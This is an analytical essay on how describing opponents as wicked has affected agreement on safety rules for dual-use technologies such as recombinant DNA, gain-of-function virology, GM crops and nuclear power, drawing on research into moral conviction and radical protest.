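# How moralized enemy framing has affected scientific coordination on dual-use technology

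## What enemy framing is and how to tell whether a safety rule is shared

Enemy framing means describing opponents in a dispute as people of bad motives or bad character, which turns a disagreement about facts or values into a fight against them. It is common in disputes over dual-use technology, which can do great good but also great harm, through misuse or accident. Such technology needs safety rules, and a rule that only one side keeps gives little protection. Historians and social scientists can therefore ask whether enemy framing has prevented opposed camps from agreeing on safety rules, helped bring such rules about, or made little difference. People who disagree about the risks of artificial intelligence now have a practical interest in the answer.

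At the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, Shi Zhengli's team studies bat coronaviruses, and before the covid-19 pandemic it grew some of them at biosafety level 2, the second lowest of four grades of laboratory protection. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet the scientist at the center of the covid lab leak controversy* (2022), Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, calls that unsafe and says a laboratory should start work on an unknown virus at a high level and lower the level only once that is prudent. Other people, whom the article does not name, have called Shi "a liar, a mass murderer".

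Ebright alleges an error, which others can dispute. The virologist Angela Rasmussen replied that the biosafety level was reasonable at the time, though she added that the pandemic was a reason to re-examine such standards. The charge of mass murder is different, because no change in laboratory procedure would answer it. Shi accepts that risky research needs more regulation, but told the magazine that critics "don't have to crucify me for that end".

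### What counts as enemy framing

Michael Ignatieff, a historian who once led the Liberal Party of Canada, distinguishes adversaries from enemies. In *The Politics of Enemies* (2022), he writes that an adversary plays by the same rules as you and accepts the result. An adversary need not be nicer or more polite than an enemy. Speakers turn an opponent into an enemy by denying them standing, the right to be believed or even taken seriously. Once listeners decide that someone cannot be trusted, they no longer have to deal with that person's ideas. *Fundamental disconnects* (Maclean's) quotes Ignatieff on how to treat someone as an adversary: "you reject arguments, not persons".

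*High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (Pournaki and Olbrich, 2026) sorts millions of German tweets by whether they contain "antagonization". A tweet counts if its author portrays a person or group as an enemy, a threat or a hostile "other", or attacks them with insults, ridicule or dehumanizing metaphors. It counts as criticism if the author objects to actions, policies or ideas but still treats the opponent as a legitimate participant. This distinction is hard to apply. When Pournaki and Olbrich separately labelled 1,000 tweets, they at first disagreed on 256 of them. Their kappa score was 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Careful readers will differ on what counts as enemy framing in borderline cases, so it helps to have the actual words.

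Their category is also wider than enemy framing because it includes calling someone a fool. That is insulting, but someone who calls an opponent a fool may still believe that the opponent means well and could learn. *We tend to see our political opponents as stupid rather than evil* (Reynolds, 2022) describes research in which Americans of either political leaning were more likely to think the other side unintelligent than immoral. If disputes over technology are similar, much of the rudeness in them is not enemy framing.

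"Enemy framing" describes the form of a statement, whether or not the statement is accurate. An accusation of bad motives can be true, since scientists sometimes lie and companies sometimes bury results. Not every question about motives is enemy framing, because adversaries in Ignatieff's sense may still examine one another's interests. For example, Peter Daszak, whose organisation had worked with the Wuhan laboratory for over 15 years, sat on the World Health Organization team that looked into the origin of the pandemic. Calling that a conflict of interest criticises his appointment, and appointing someone else would have fixed the problem. It would be enemy framing to say that he joined the team to hide a crime.

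Enemy framing is different from moral condemnation of a technology, though people often confuse the two. The National Library of Medicine's *Engineering the Genes* recounts that when biologists learned to move genes between species in the 1970s, some people asked whether a living thing has a nature of its own that nobody should violate. Someone who answers yes thinks the technique is wrong whatever its benefits, but can say so without criticizing the people who use it. Such a view is a moral conviction, an attitude based on right and wrong rather than on preference or a weighing of harms and benefits. Moral conviction may well make enemy framing more tempting, but that psychological claim needs its own evidence.

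Forceful criticism of an argument or a practice is also different from enemy framing. In MIT Technology Review's *Inside the risky bat-virus engineering that links America to Wuhan* (2021), Ebright likens the protection used in Wuhan to that of an American dentist's office, which is harsh but entirely about containment. Ralph Baric, an American virologist who had collaborated with Shi, made the same complaint more mildly, saying he would never argue for studying the bat viruses at biosafety level 2. Ian Lipkin, who had co-written a leading paper for a natural origin of the pandemic, also said that the work should not have happened at that level. People who disagreed about where the virus began therefore made the same criticism, which is some evidence that one can make it without taking a side in that dispute.

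Words like "reckless" may describe an experiment or the character of the person who ran it, and readers can tell which only from context.

### Who attacks whom

The effect of an attack probably depends on who makes it. Experts who attack other experts may have to review the same papers and sit on the same committees as their targets, so an accusation of dishonesty can damage the bodies that would write a rule. The same person can also move between criticism and enemy framing, so it makes more sense to classify statements than speakers. Ebright's complaint about biosafety levels alleged an error, but he also told Undark, in *Gain-of-Function Research*, that a federal research institute was "lying, brazenly" about which viruses a funding pause had covered.

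A politician who attacks an expert may control budgets and can summon the expert to a hearing. In a dispute over American money for virus research in Wuhan, Senator Rand Paul accused Anthony Fauci, then head of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, of "trying to obscure responsibility for 4 million people dying". Fauci replied that Paul did not know what he was talking about and that if anybody was lying, it was Paul. Calling Paul ignorant was rude but did not question his motives. Paul's accusation and Fauci's charge of lying were both attacks on character, so both men used enemy framing.

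Campaigners usually lack such powers and rely on publicity. They may use hostile tactics without calling anyone wicked. Jeremy Rifkin, a critic of biotechnology, interrupted a meeting of the National Academy of Sciences in 1977 until the organisers let him speak. This was outside pressure, meaning threats of bans, lawsuits, legislation or public disgrace that the people doing the work cannot ignore. An account of his influence has to separate that pressure from any claim he may have made that the scientists were bad people.

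Companies also attack critics, and they have lawyers and public relations staff to help. In 1962 the pesticide maker Velsicol wrote to the publisher of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, a book about the harm pesticides do, and suggested that sinister influences lay behind attacks on the chemical industry. Such critics face an opponent with far more money, and the threat of a lawsuit may silence people who would withstand an insult.

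Some of these speakers seem more prone to enemy framing than others. *Dealing with bad guys* (Fischer, Ingold and colleagues, 2016) examined nine Swiss policy processes for the "devil shift", the tendency to see opponents as more powerful and more evil than they are. Interest groups, political parties and powerful actors showed more of it than state bodies and actors with little power. Swiss policy-making differs greatly from an American Senate hearing, so this is only a weak reason to expect officials who draft a rule to be less prone to enemy framing than the groups lobbying over the rule.

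Reporters can also give a biased account of who attacked whom. Scientists who favour a natural origin of covid-19 wrote a letter of complaint about two Rutgers scientists who favour a laboratory leak, and the journal *Science* covered the dispute. Pielke, in *What a COVID-19 Food Fight Says About Scientific Discourse*, objects that the article credited one side with "peer-reviewed studies" and called the other a "constant presence" on social media, when both phrases applied to both sides. *Science* also had to correct a false claim about one of the Rutgers scientists.

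### The four technologies

Most of the evidence comes from four technologies. Around each one, people formed camps, meaning groups whose members take the same side and see one another as allies. The camps do not always follow the divide between insiders, who do or fund the work, and outsiders, who do neither but want a say in it.

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined together from different organisms. In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen moved a gene from one organism into another of a different species, and the second organism copied the gene and used it. Bacteria could now make insulin or human growth hormone in large amounts. Critics feared that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease or disrupt the environment, and some objected to moving genes between species at all. Among biologists, Maxine Singer and Mark Ptashne defended the research, while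 George Wald, Ruth Hubbard and Jonathan King opposed it. According to the National Library of Medicine, the two sides also disagreed about whether laypeople had any right to a say.

The disputed kind of gain-of-function research alters a virus or other pathogen in ways that can make it spread more easily or do more harm. Researchers do this to learn which natural changes to watch for. In the best-known experiments, they took H5N1, an avian flu that kills about 60 percent of the people it infects but hardly spreads between them, and made it spread through the air among ferrets. Critics fear that such a virus might escape or that somebody might misuse the published method. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist, told Undark that no other experiment could have shown that this flu can spread by air among mammals. Simon Wain-Hobson, also a microbiologist, counters that nobody can predict the next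 pandemic and that the work therefore lacks its main justification. For years, most people on both sides were scientists, but many politicians joined them after 2020.

Genetically modified crops carry genes that breeders have inserted in the laboratory, most often to let the plant survive a weedkiller or to poison the insects that eat it. Seed companies and many plant scientists and farmers support these crops. Opponents include environmental groups, organic growers and some consumer organisations, and they have feared harm to health, the spread of the new genes to wild plants, and the control of seed by a few companies. The crops are dual-use only in a loose sense. Herbicide-tolerant maize would not be an effective weapon, and the harm people fear from it would come by accident or as a side effect of ordinary use.

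Nuclear power stations split uranium atoms and use the heat to make electricity. Utilities, reactor builders and government agencies have promoted the technology. Environmental groups, people living near the plants and some scientists and engineers have opposed it, fearing accidents that release radioactive material, waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years, and the spread of nuclear weapons. Nuclear power is dual-use in the older sense of civil and military, because a plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can enrich it further for a bomb, and used fuel contains plutonium. It is also dual-use in the other sense, because accidents are a danger.

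### When a safety rule counts as shared

Many of the rules in these disputes concern containment, meaning physical barriers or weakened organisms that keep an experiment from escaping the laboratory. The American guidelines for recombinant DNA graded the physical barriers from P1 to P4, and today's biosafety levels are graded similarly from 1 to 4. At level 1, staff wear a lab coat and gloves as needed. Level 2 adds eye protection and the sterilising of waste. At level 3, for serious diseases that spread through the air, a laboratory has two sets of self-closing, locking doors, filtered air and medical checks on its staff. Level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, adds full protective suits with their own air supply. For biological containment, researchers use a strain so weakened that it should die outside the laboratory.

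A moratorium is a halt, usually temporary, to a kind of work. Researchers can agree to one, or others can impose it on them. The flu researchers agreed to one in 2012, after colleagues called them reckless. Two years later, the US National Institutes of Health imposed another by freezing new funding for certain experiments, which stopped work at 18 laboratories.

A shared safety rule is a rule, written or customary, that people from opposed camps accept and follow. Three conditions, taken in order, make it possible to compare cases as different as a flu laboratory and a power station:

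1. A rule was adopted, or a custom formed that people could recognise and could break.
2. People from opposed camps followed it.
3. It lasted.

An open letter or a proposal does not meet the first condition, however many people sign it.

The second is harder to apply to campaigners, who seldom run laboratories and so cannot follow a containment rule the way a virologist does. They follow a rule if they work through the procedures it sets up, such as hearings and review boards, and do not use other means to stop work it permits. They may still want a stricter rule. Ignatieff says that the losers of an election accept the result until the next contest begins, and the same attitude is enough here. People who obey a rule under protest while trying to overturn its authority are complying with it but hardly accepting it.

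People also have to agree roughly on what a rule covers before anyone can tell whether they followed it. The philosopher Nicholas Evans told Undark that with gain-of-function research, "no one agrees on what it is". Exemptions cause a related problem, because if they are granted freely, people can comply with a rule that changes very little. The American funding freeze had a clause for urgent work, and MIT Technology Review found that every study that applied for an exemption received one.

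How long a safety rule must hold to count as lasting depends on the rule. A moratorium is meant to be temporary, so it has lasted if it held until the agreed date or until both camps accepted a replacement. For a permanent rule, age matters less than whether the rule has held when one camp would have gained by breaking it.

A rule can meet all three conditions even if the rhetoric around it had no effect. An accident, for instance, may make people both angrier and more willing to regulate, so that insults and agreement appear together without either causing the other. To show that enemy framing mattered, one needs evidence that it changed what someone did, such as a negotiator who walked out because of an insult or one who gave way for fear of disgrace.

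A shared rule may also be a bad one. The Wuhan laboratory broke no rules by working at biosafety level 2, according to the biosecurity expert Filippa Lentzos, and laboratories elsewhere commonly grew little-known animal viruses at the same level. Even Ebright acknowledged that American guidelines reserved level 3 for just three coronaviruses. So laboratories in rival countries were following much the same standard, which Baric and Ebright both think was too lax. Casadevall worries instead that society will overreact and regulate the field so heavily that useful experiments never happen.

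## The case that enemy framing prevents shared rules

In February 1975, researchers from around the world met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and concluded that recombinant DNA research should go ahead under strict guidelines. Scientists cite this meeting most often as a model for agreeing on safety rules. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who helped organise it, doubted in a 2008 essay in *Nature* that such a meeting could succeed again. InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* quotes him as saying that a conference that sought consensus among "such contentious views" would be "doomed to acrimony and policy stagnation".

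Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, recall that the urgent question at Asilomar was whether the experiments could harm public health, and that ethics and law were deliberately left off the agenda. Twenty years later, people were arguing about ethics. Religious leaders from 80 faiths and denominations had just opposed patents on human genes, which they regarded as creations of God. Berg and Singer thought that such clashes between belief and scientific aims confounded the discussion, and they objected to critics "inferring evil intent", a form of enemy framing.

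Neither essay quite argues that enemy framing prevents shared rules. The 2008 remark is about contentious views, which people can hold without thinking their opponents wicked. The 1995 essay mentions "demagogic commentators" and scientists who lost patience, but it credits public discussion in the 1970s with producing a consensus for the cautious approach many scientists wanted. Getting from Berg's worry to the stronger claim requires an account of how hostility stops people from agreeing, which comes mostly from psychologists. *The Problem with Morality* (Kovacheff, Schwartz and colleagues, 2018) argues that moral convictions impair the progress of society, and the rejection of science and technology is one of its two main examples.

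### How a preference becomes a refusal

According to this argument, people who merely disliked a technology come to see it as wrong, and compromise over it then looks like complicity. Those in the same camp who would accept a compromise learn to keep quiet. Eventually the camps stop listening to each other, and evidence about the actual hazard no longer reaches the people who need it. Enemy framing could speed this up in two ways. It may make the technology seem immoral because people seen as wicked promote it. It also makes bargaining harder, since a deal with a villain looks worse than a deal with someone who is honestly mistaken.

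Psychologists have studied the beginning of this sequence most thoroughly. In *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021) distinguish moral convictions from preferences, such as a taste in music, and from conventions, such as driving on the right. They ask people how far their feelings about an issue reflect their core moral beliefs, usually on a five-point scale, rather than deciding in advance which issues are moral. Two people can therefore share an opinion that is a moral conviction for only one of them. In an example from Luttrell and Togans (2021), one person rejects meat because producing it seems immoral and another because they dislike the taste.

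Moral convictions feel like facts to the people who hold them. Skitka and colleagues report a meta-analysis of 21 issues in which the strength of a moral conviction correlated at 0.50 with seeing one's position as objectively true, and at 0.44 with thinking it applies in every time and place (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Someone who denies an obvious fact can easily seem dishonest, though this is an inference that the meta-analysis did not test.

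The findings on authority matter more for safety rules. In 2006 the US Supreme Court upheld the power of states to decide whether to legalise physician-assisted suicide. People's reactions depended on the strength of their moral conviction about assisted suicide, not on their earlier opinion of the Court. A containment rule works only if people who lose before a review board still accept the board, and those with strong convictions may not. Skitka and colleagues also connect moral conviction with resistance to procedural solutions. In a 2005 study by Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis, groups whose members disagreed about an issue they saw as moral had trouble agreeing even on a procedure for settling it.

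### What people give up to avoid a compromise

In *No Compromise*, Ryan (2017) examined whether people with moralized attitudes oppose compromise even when doing so leaves them worse off. Pacific Standard's *Why Political Compromise Is So Hard* describes a first study, in which 1,610 people gave their views on five political issues. Those who saw an issue in moral terms were less willing to compromise on it, whether or not their position was extreme. How important the issue was to them and how much it affected their own lives predicted their willingness to compromise less well.

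Ryan chose Social Security, the American public pension programme, for a second study because few people think of it as a moral question. The 1,345 respondents compared two candidates who shared their view, one of whom was willing to negotiate on part of it. Relative support for the flexible candidate differed by about 11 points on a 100-point scale between people with the weakest and strongest moral conviction, and by 13 points between people with mild and extreme opinions.

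Ryan also offered these respondents money. They could take $4, but then $5 would go to a campaign group on the other side of the Social Security debate. They could also choose smaller sums, or nothing for anyone. When the money would have gone to the Tea Party Patriots, a conservative group, 65 percent of respondents took nothing. When it would have gone to a progressive group, 44 percent did. These refusals are weaker evidence about morality than they first appear. People with stronger moral convictions did refuse more often, but the relationship was only borderline statistically significant. Refusing may also have been sensible, since someone who cares about pensions could reasonably think that giving the opposing lobby $5 would do more harm than keeping $4 would do good.

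If people refuse money that also benefits their opponents, offering them more can make matters worse, as Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) found in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*. They presented hypothetical peace deals to 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, all of whom opposed the concessions involved. Some were absolutists, who would refuse a concession however much their own people gained from it. Among the settlers, 46 percent took that position on giving up land.

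Each respondent saw one of three versions of a deal, chosen at random. In one experiment with settlers, the basic version was that Israel would give up 99 percent of the West Bank and take in no Palestinian refugees. The second version added a billion dollars a year from the United States for 100 years. The third included no money, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them. This concession changed nothing in practice, because the basic deal already kept the refugees out of Israel.

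Money softened opposition among people who were not absolutists, as an economist would expect. Absolutists responded to the added benefits with more anger and disgust, and more support for violence against the deals. The symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. Among absolutist settlers, they cut the odds of intense support for violence by three quarters. Among absolutist students, a symbolic concession by Israel roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. Respondents did not become more confident that the deal would work, so they were probably reacting to the gesture itself.

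These experiments concern land and holy places, but some people also treat a technology as sacred. In *Emerging sacred values*, Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues (2009) found that some Iranians saw their country's nuclear programme this way and disapproved more of deals to end it when the deals included money. The programme was fairly new, so a value can become sacred without centuries of history. The sample was small, at 75 people according to Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off*. The same article mentions a similar result among students at Indonesian religious schools, who became less willing to compromise over Islamic law when researchers offered a material incentive.

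More recent papers disagree about how far to generalise. *What Sustains Wars* (2025) concludes from behavioural and brain studies that paying off committed fighters could backfire and that business-like negotiation would probably fail in intractable conflicts. By contrast, *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* (2021) found that non-religious Israelis could change their attitudes when they learned that continued conflict threatened their country's democracy. People may hold democracy as a moral conviction, so this result fits the finding that people weigh one sacred value against another more readily than against money.

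### Whether rhetoric creates moral convictions

Most of these studies sort people by convictions they already have. The argument about enemy framing requires that someone's choice of words produced those convictions, and the studies cannot test that.

*Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* (Kodapanakkal and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence here that moral language can make people less willing to compromise. In three experiments with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 American adults, participants read a moral message against a new data technology (crime surveillance or hiring algorithms), a non-moral message against it, or a control message. Both kinds of argument persuaded people. The moral arguments also led people to see the technology more as a moral issue and made them less willing to compromise, both in what they said and in how they behaved, while the non-moral arguments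 led people to see it less as a moral issue. The pattern held in all three samples. The results suggest that campaigners can use non-moral arguments to win people over without making a later agreement harder.

Exploratory analyses in the same work suggest that anger and disgust may drive moralization, and that thinking about financial cost may reverse it. Enemy framing presumably provokes much anger, so it would likely moralize an issue too. But the messages in these experiments argued against technologies, and a person can call a hiring algorithm unjust without calling the employer wicked.

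There is less evidence for the later part of the sequence, in which moderates fall silent and information stops crossing between camps. Ryan's respondents rated a candidate lower for being flexible, which gives politicians with moderate views a reason to hide them. Luttrell and Togans cite research in which people with moralized attitudes kept their distance, physically and psychologically, from those who disagreed and showed them more animosity. Such people seem unlikely to exchange technical information freely, but keeping away from a stranger in a psychology study is very different from ignoring a rival laboratory's results. The dispute over the Wuhan laboratory is a counterexample, since Lipkin and Ebright made the same complaint about its safety level from opposite sides.

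### Objections

Almost all participants in these studies were members of the public, and none was negotiating a safety rule. Scientists on a committee have reasons to keep talking that survey respondents lack, because they will have to work under the committee's decision. They can also compromise by degrees. Someone who wants an experiment done at P4 and someone who would allow it at P2 can settle on P3, but it is hard to imagine a halfway point on whether genes are creations of God.

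Leaders may nonetheless share their followers' convictions, or have to answer to followers who hold them. Ginges and colleagues quote Ghazi Hamad, then a spokesman for the Hamas-led Palestinian government, who wanted Israel to apologise for 1948 before any negotiation over the right of return. A former Israeli general, Isaac Ben Israel, wanted Hamas to recognise Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state before any dealings with it. Both wanted a gesture first, much like the absolutists in the surveys, but two quotations chosen to illustrate a point cannot show what leaders generally do. *Reframing Sacred Values* compares interviews with leaders to the responses of their constituents. In Iran, public feeling did not prevent a bargain. In 2015 the government agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, even though some Iranians had found that sort of bargain offensive.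 The United States left the agreement three years later, so it does not show that such bargains last.

A more serious difficulty is that moral conviction about an issue is different from hatred of opponents. In Ryan's earlier surveys, people who saw an issue as moral felt more anger and disgust towards those who disagreed, by perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the scale. That link is substantial, but many people with strong convictions have no particular hatred of their opponents. Hatred could also lead to moral conviction, if people who already loathe a company decide that its products must be immoral.

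Moral language need not blame anyone, either. *Should governments moralize health?* (2025) distinguishes messages that call a behaviour good, which probably evoke approval and admiration, from messages that call its absence or its opposite bad, which probably evoke blame and resentment. Telling biologists that protecting the laboratory's neighbours is admirable and telling them that anyone who resists the rule is a menace are both moral framing, but only the second is enemy framing. A direct test would have people negotiate a rule after half had read criticism of the other side's conduct and half had read an attack on its character. None of the experiments above did this, so they offer only evidence by analogy that enemy framing prevents agreement.

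Moral conviction can also help sustain a rule. In 1995 Berg and Singer wrote that many scientists thought nobody should even consider altering genes that pass to future generations without proof of benefit and "absolute assurance of complete safety". Scientists who find an experiment unthinkable will keep a rule against it even when breaking the rule would benefit them. Refusing to compromise prevents shared rules mainly when the two camps find different things unacceptable.

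Finally, some of the acrimony that Berg saw as an obstacle to a new agreement may have come from what the Asilomar agreement left out. *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay on the governance of gene editing in Issues in Science and Technology, criticises the scientists at Asilomar for considering little beyond accidental escape from the laboratory. They did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms or the effects on farmers, and the essay treats the later dispute over modified crops as a reopening of these excluded questions. If the essay is right, leaving out contentious questions again would only postpone the conflict.

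### What to expect in the four cases

If enemy framing prevents shared rules, camps should find it easier to agree while they are arguing about hazards than after accusations of bad character have become common. The order of events matters because people also become abusive after talks have failed for some other reason.

If enemy framing prevents shared rules, the rule on recombinant DNA should have come from people who trusted one another's motives, and it should have run into trouble wherever critics accused the scientists of bad faith. A lasting rule that both sides wrote amid such accusations would be strong evidence against this view.

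If enemy framing prevents shared rules, the flu researchers' 2012 moratorium should have been easier to agree on than any rule proposed since politicians joined the gain-of-function dispute. A breakdown in agreement after 2020 would only weakly support this claim, because the pandemic changed much more than the tone of the debate.

Genetically modified crops should be the hardest case, at least where people object to them on moral grounds. Ginges and colleagues say that people can turn farming a certain crop into a sacred value. Cheaper food or payments to farmers would then do little to win over committed opponents and might anger them. A concession that recognised their right to refuse the crops might do more, even if it hardly changed what anyone grew.

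If enemy framing prevents shared rules, utilities and anti-nuclear campaigners should agree on few rules for nuclear power. Utilities should find it easier to agree with one another, because commercial competitors seldom regard each other as evil. Rules agreed among utilities would be weak evidence about enemy framing unless campaigners also came to accept them.

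## The case that hostile pressure brings rules about

A laboratory that skips a precaution saves time and money, but if a microbe escapes, most of the people it infects will be outside the laboratory. The people who work there therefore have little reason to accept a binding rule when asked politely. On this view, they accept one when refusing would be worse for them than complying, and angry critics make refusing worse.

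### Why insiders might need a threat

Suppose a laboratory would lose 10 units, in money and delay, by taking a precaution. The precaution would prevent an expected 100 units of harm, of which only 1 would fall on the laboratory. By refusing, the director saves the laboratory a net 9 units and leaves everyone else 99 worse off. Now suppose critics create a 20 percent chance that the city will ban the work if the director refuses, and the laboratory would lose 60 units from a ban. Refusing now carries an expected loss of 13 units (12 from the possible ban and 1 from the possible accident), so the director does better to take the precaution.

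The threat of a ban gives a laboratory director reason to take a precaution only if taking it makes the ban less likely. Critics who think the director is wicked may demand a ban whatever the laboratory does, and then the director might as well refuse. Enemy framing can therefore make the threat less effective even as it strengthens the demand for a ban. Defenders of hostile pressure can answer that radicals can call for a ban while moderates in the same camp offer to settle for a rule.

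In the 1970s, Science for the People, an organisation of left-wing American scientists that grew out of opposition to the Vietnam War, made a political version of the argument. It held that research is not neutral, because the people who fund it and build careers on it also decide which of its risks deserve attention. In an open letter to the Asilomar meeting, members complained that technicians, cleaners and neighbours might be the first to fall ill after an accident but had no part in the decision.

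Scholars who criticise scientific self-regulation make a similar point without accusing anyone of greed. *CRISPR Democracy*, which criticises Asilomar's narrow agenda, is partly about who chose the questions. If experts on containment define the problem as one of containment, they will conclude, perhaps sincerely, that they are the right people to solve it. Someone who has worked for twenty years without an accident can honestly overestimate how safe the work is, and goodwill will not correct the mistake.

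Outsiders then have to force their way into the decision, and condemnation can help them do it. An accusation of recklessness makes the news more easily than a technical objection, and it reaches people who did not know the research was happening nearby. Some of them may demand a say, as residents did in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council held hearings on recombinant DNA in 1976.

### What radicals do for moderates

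The radical flank effect is the way a movement's radicals raise or lower support for its moderates. The Conversation's *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil-fuel divestment transformed the climate debate* quotes Russell Train, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency in the 1970s, describing the favourable kind. Train said of David Brower, a combative environmentalist, "He makes it so easy for the rest of us to be reasonable."

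Herbert Haines, the sociologist who coined the term "radical flank effect", studied donations to seven major American civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022). He argued that white donors responded to the radical groups by giving more to the moderate ones. But donation records cannot establish whether the radical tactics or the support for moderates came first. Radicals sometimes adopt drastic tactics to stand out because moderates are already gaining support.

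*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments. In the first, 1,116 people read about two animal rights groups. The second group was the same for everyone, a moderate one that held orderly demonstrations outside factory farms. The first group marched peacefully in some participants' version, while in others' it blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails over meat trucks and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. Average support for the moderate group on a seven-point scale was 5.01 among people who had read about the peaceful marchers and 5.25 among those who had read about the radicals.

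The second experiment, with 1,656 people and two climate groups, gave a similar result. Support for the moderates rose from 69 to 73 on a 100-point scale, and willingness to attend their events or sign their petitions rose from 49 to 53. These gains are small, and the radicals lost support. In the first experiment, support for the first group averaged 3.94 when it was peaceful and 2.99 when it was not.

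Simpson and colleagues also varied what the first group wanted. Some participants read that it sought less cruel farming, and others that it wanted people to stop eating animals. The more radical demand did not increase support for the moderates in either experiment. The paper suggests that the public may learn more from a group's actions than from its words. If so, calling a company evil would do little for the moderates unless someone also took disruptive action, such as blocking its gates. However, the experiments did not test insults separately, and a radical demand is different from an attack on someone's character. The design may also have exaggerated the contrast, because participants read about one group right after the other.

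The effects of real protests are harder to isolate. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway around London, for most of a week. The polling company YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after for Social Change Lab, a research organisation, and Markus Ostarek and colleagues published an analysis of the results (2024). Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. A United Nations climate conference during the same fortnight could alone have caused that rise. The stronger evidence is that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown most also tended to warm most to Friends of the Earth.

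Even so, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with greater support for climate policies. If anything, the relationship was slightly negative, though not statistically significant. This matters for the argument about safety rules because a rule is a policy, and people can think better of a moderate organisation without supporting the policies it proposes.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) found in *The Radical Flank* that a violent faction increased support for moderates in a British experiment with 485 people. In an American experiment with 455 people, the radicals lost support but the moderates did not gain any. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a French experiment in which 8,001 people were shown protests ranging from a peaceful march to damaged infrastructure. The extreme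 protests did not increase support for a more moderate group, and they reduced support for measures such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies.

German newspaper readers reacted to radical climate protests according to their politics. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments about two climate groups, the moderate Fridays for Future and the more radical Last Generation. For every ten articles about Last Generation in the previous month, the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future rose by 7 percent at a left-leaning outlet and fell by 5 percent at a right-leaning one. The study found no lasting gain for the moderates anywhere. Commenters are an unusual group, but the split is a bad sign for shared safety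 rules, which need support from the camp the radicals are attacking.

### Attention at the price of sympathy

The tactics protesters use to get noticed often make people dislike them. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump, with 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia. Blocking highways, vandalising property and similar actions reduced support for the movement in all six experiments. In five, they also reduced support for its central cause, largely regardless of participants' prior views on the issue. Observers saw the actions as immoral, felt less emotional connection to the protesters and so identified with them less.

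Most of these actions were physical, but *Activist's Dilemma*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, lists inflammatory rhetoric with threats of violence and major disruption as things people tend to see as immoral. Activists may not expect this reaction. Feinberg and colleagues found that 114 of the 121 activists they surveyed were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, and that those surveyed generally believed it would win the public over.

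There is stronger evidence that disruptive protests make the protesters unpopular than that they reduce support for the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which blockades and spray paint put people off the activists but did not reduce support for the wider climate movement. Joly similarly reports that people disliked protests that obstruct the public, but their support for the protesters' goals did not change significantly.

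Hostile pressure can work even if nobody likes the critics, provided that insiders fear them or officials feel they must respond. Just Stop Oil is a good test because so few people liked it. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) reports a survey in which only 16 percent of the public viewed the group favourably. Yet after a surge in coverage of the group, the number of British newspaper articles mentioning oil or gas licences, the subject of its main demand, rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August. In March 2025 Just Stop Oil announced an end to its disruptive protests and said that it had won its demand for no new licences.

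That claim of victory is hard to assess. The Labour Party had adopted a policy of ending new licences, but Berglund and colleagues do not show that the protests caused it. In a small survey of 250 people in July 2023, 83 percent had heard of the group, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately. The Conservative government used the group to attack Labour, which a minister called the "political wing of Just Stop Oil", and cited the protests to justify harsher penalties for protesters. A radical group can therefore give opponents a way to discredit moderates, and the people it threatens may restrict protest instead of changing their own conduct.

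### Weapons that became unthinkable

The history of weapons supports this view better than the protest experiments do, because in several cases condemnation preceded a rule that powerful governments went on to follow. Gas had a bad reputation before any army used it on a large scale. The armies of the First World War used it anyway, and BackStory's *Rules of Engagement* mentions an estimate that 40 percent of artillery shells carried chemicals by the end of the war. In 1925 governments agreed on the Geneva Protocol against using such weapons, though many people doubted that it would hold.

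In the Second World War the United States did not use gas against Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels in the Pacific, where it would have been very effective and Japan could not have retaliated in kind. In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald argue that fear of retaliation therefore cannot fully explain this restraint. They also attribute both sides' poor preparation for chemical warfare partly to the stigma that had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. Moral condemnation could thus restrain even generals who had no moral objection to gas, because it had already left them without the equipment.

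The stigma survived a serious violation. Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, observes that a chemical weapons attack in Syria in 2013 provoked an international response that more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not. Both sides denied using the weapons, and Syria then joined the treaty that bans them. Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, takes the denials as a sign that no one who wants to be accepted as a legitimate government can admit to such an attack. The taboo still has limits, since it did not prevent the attack.

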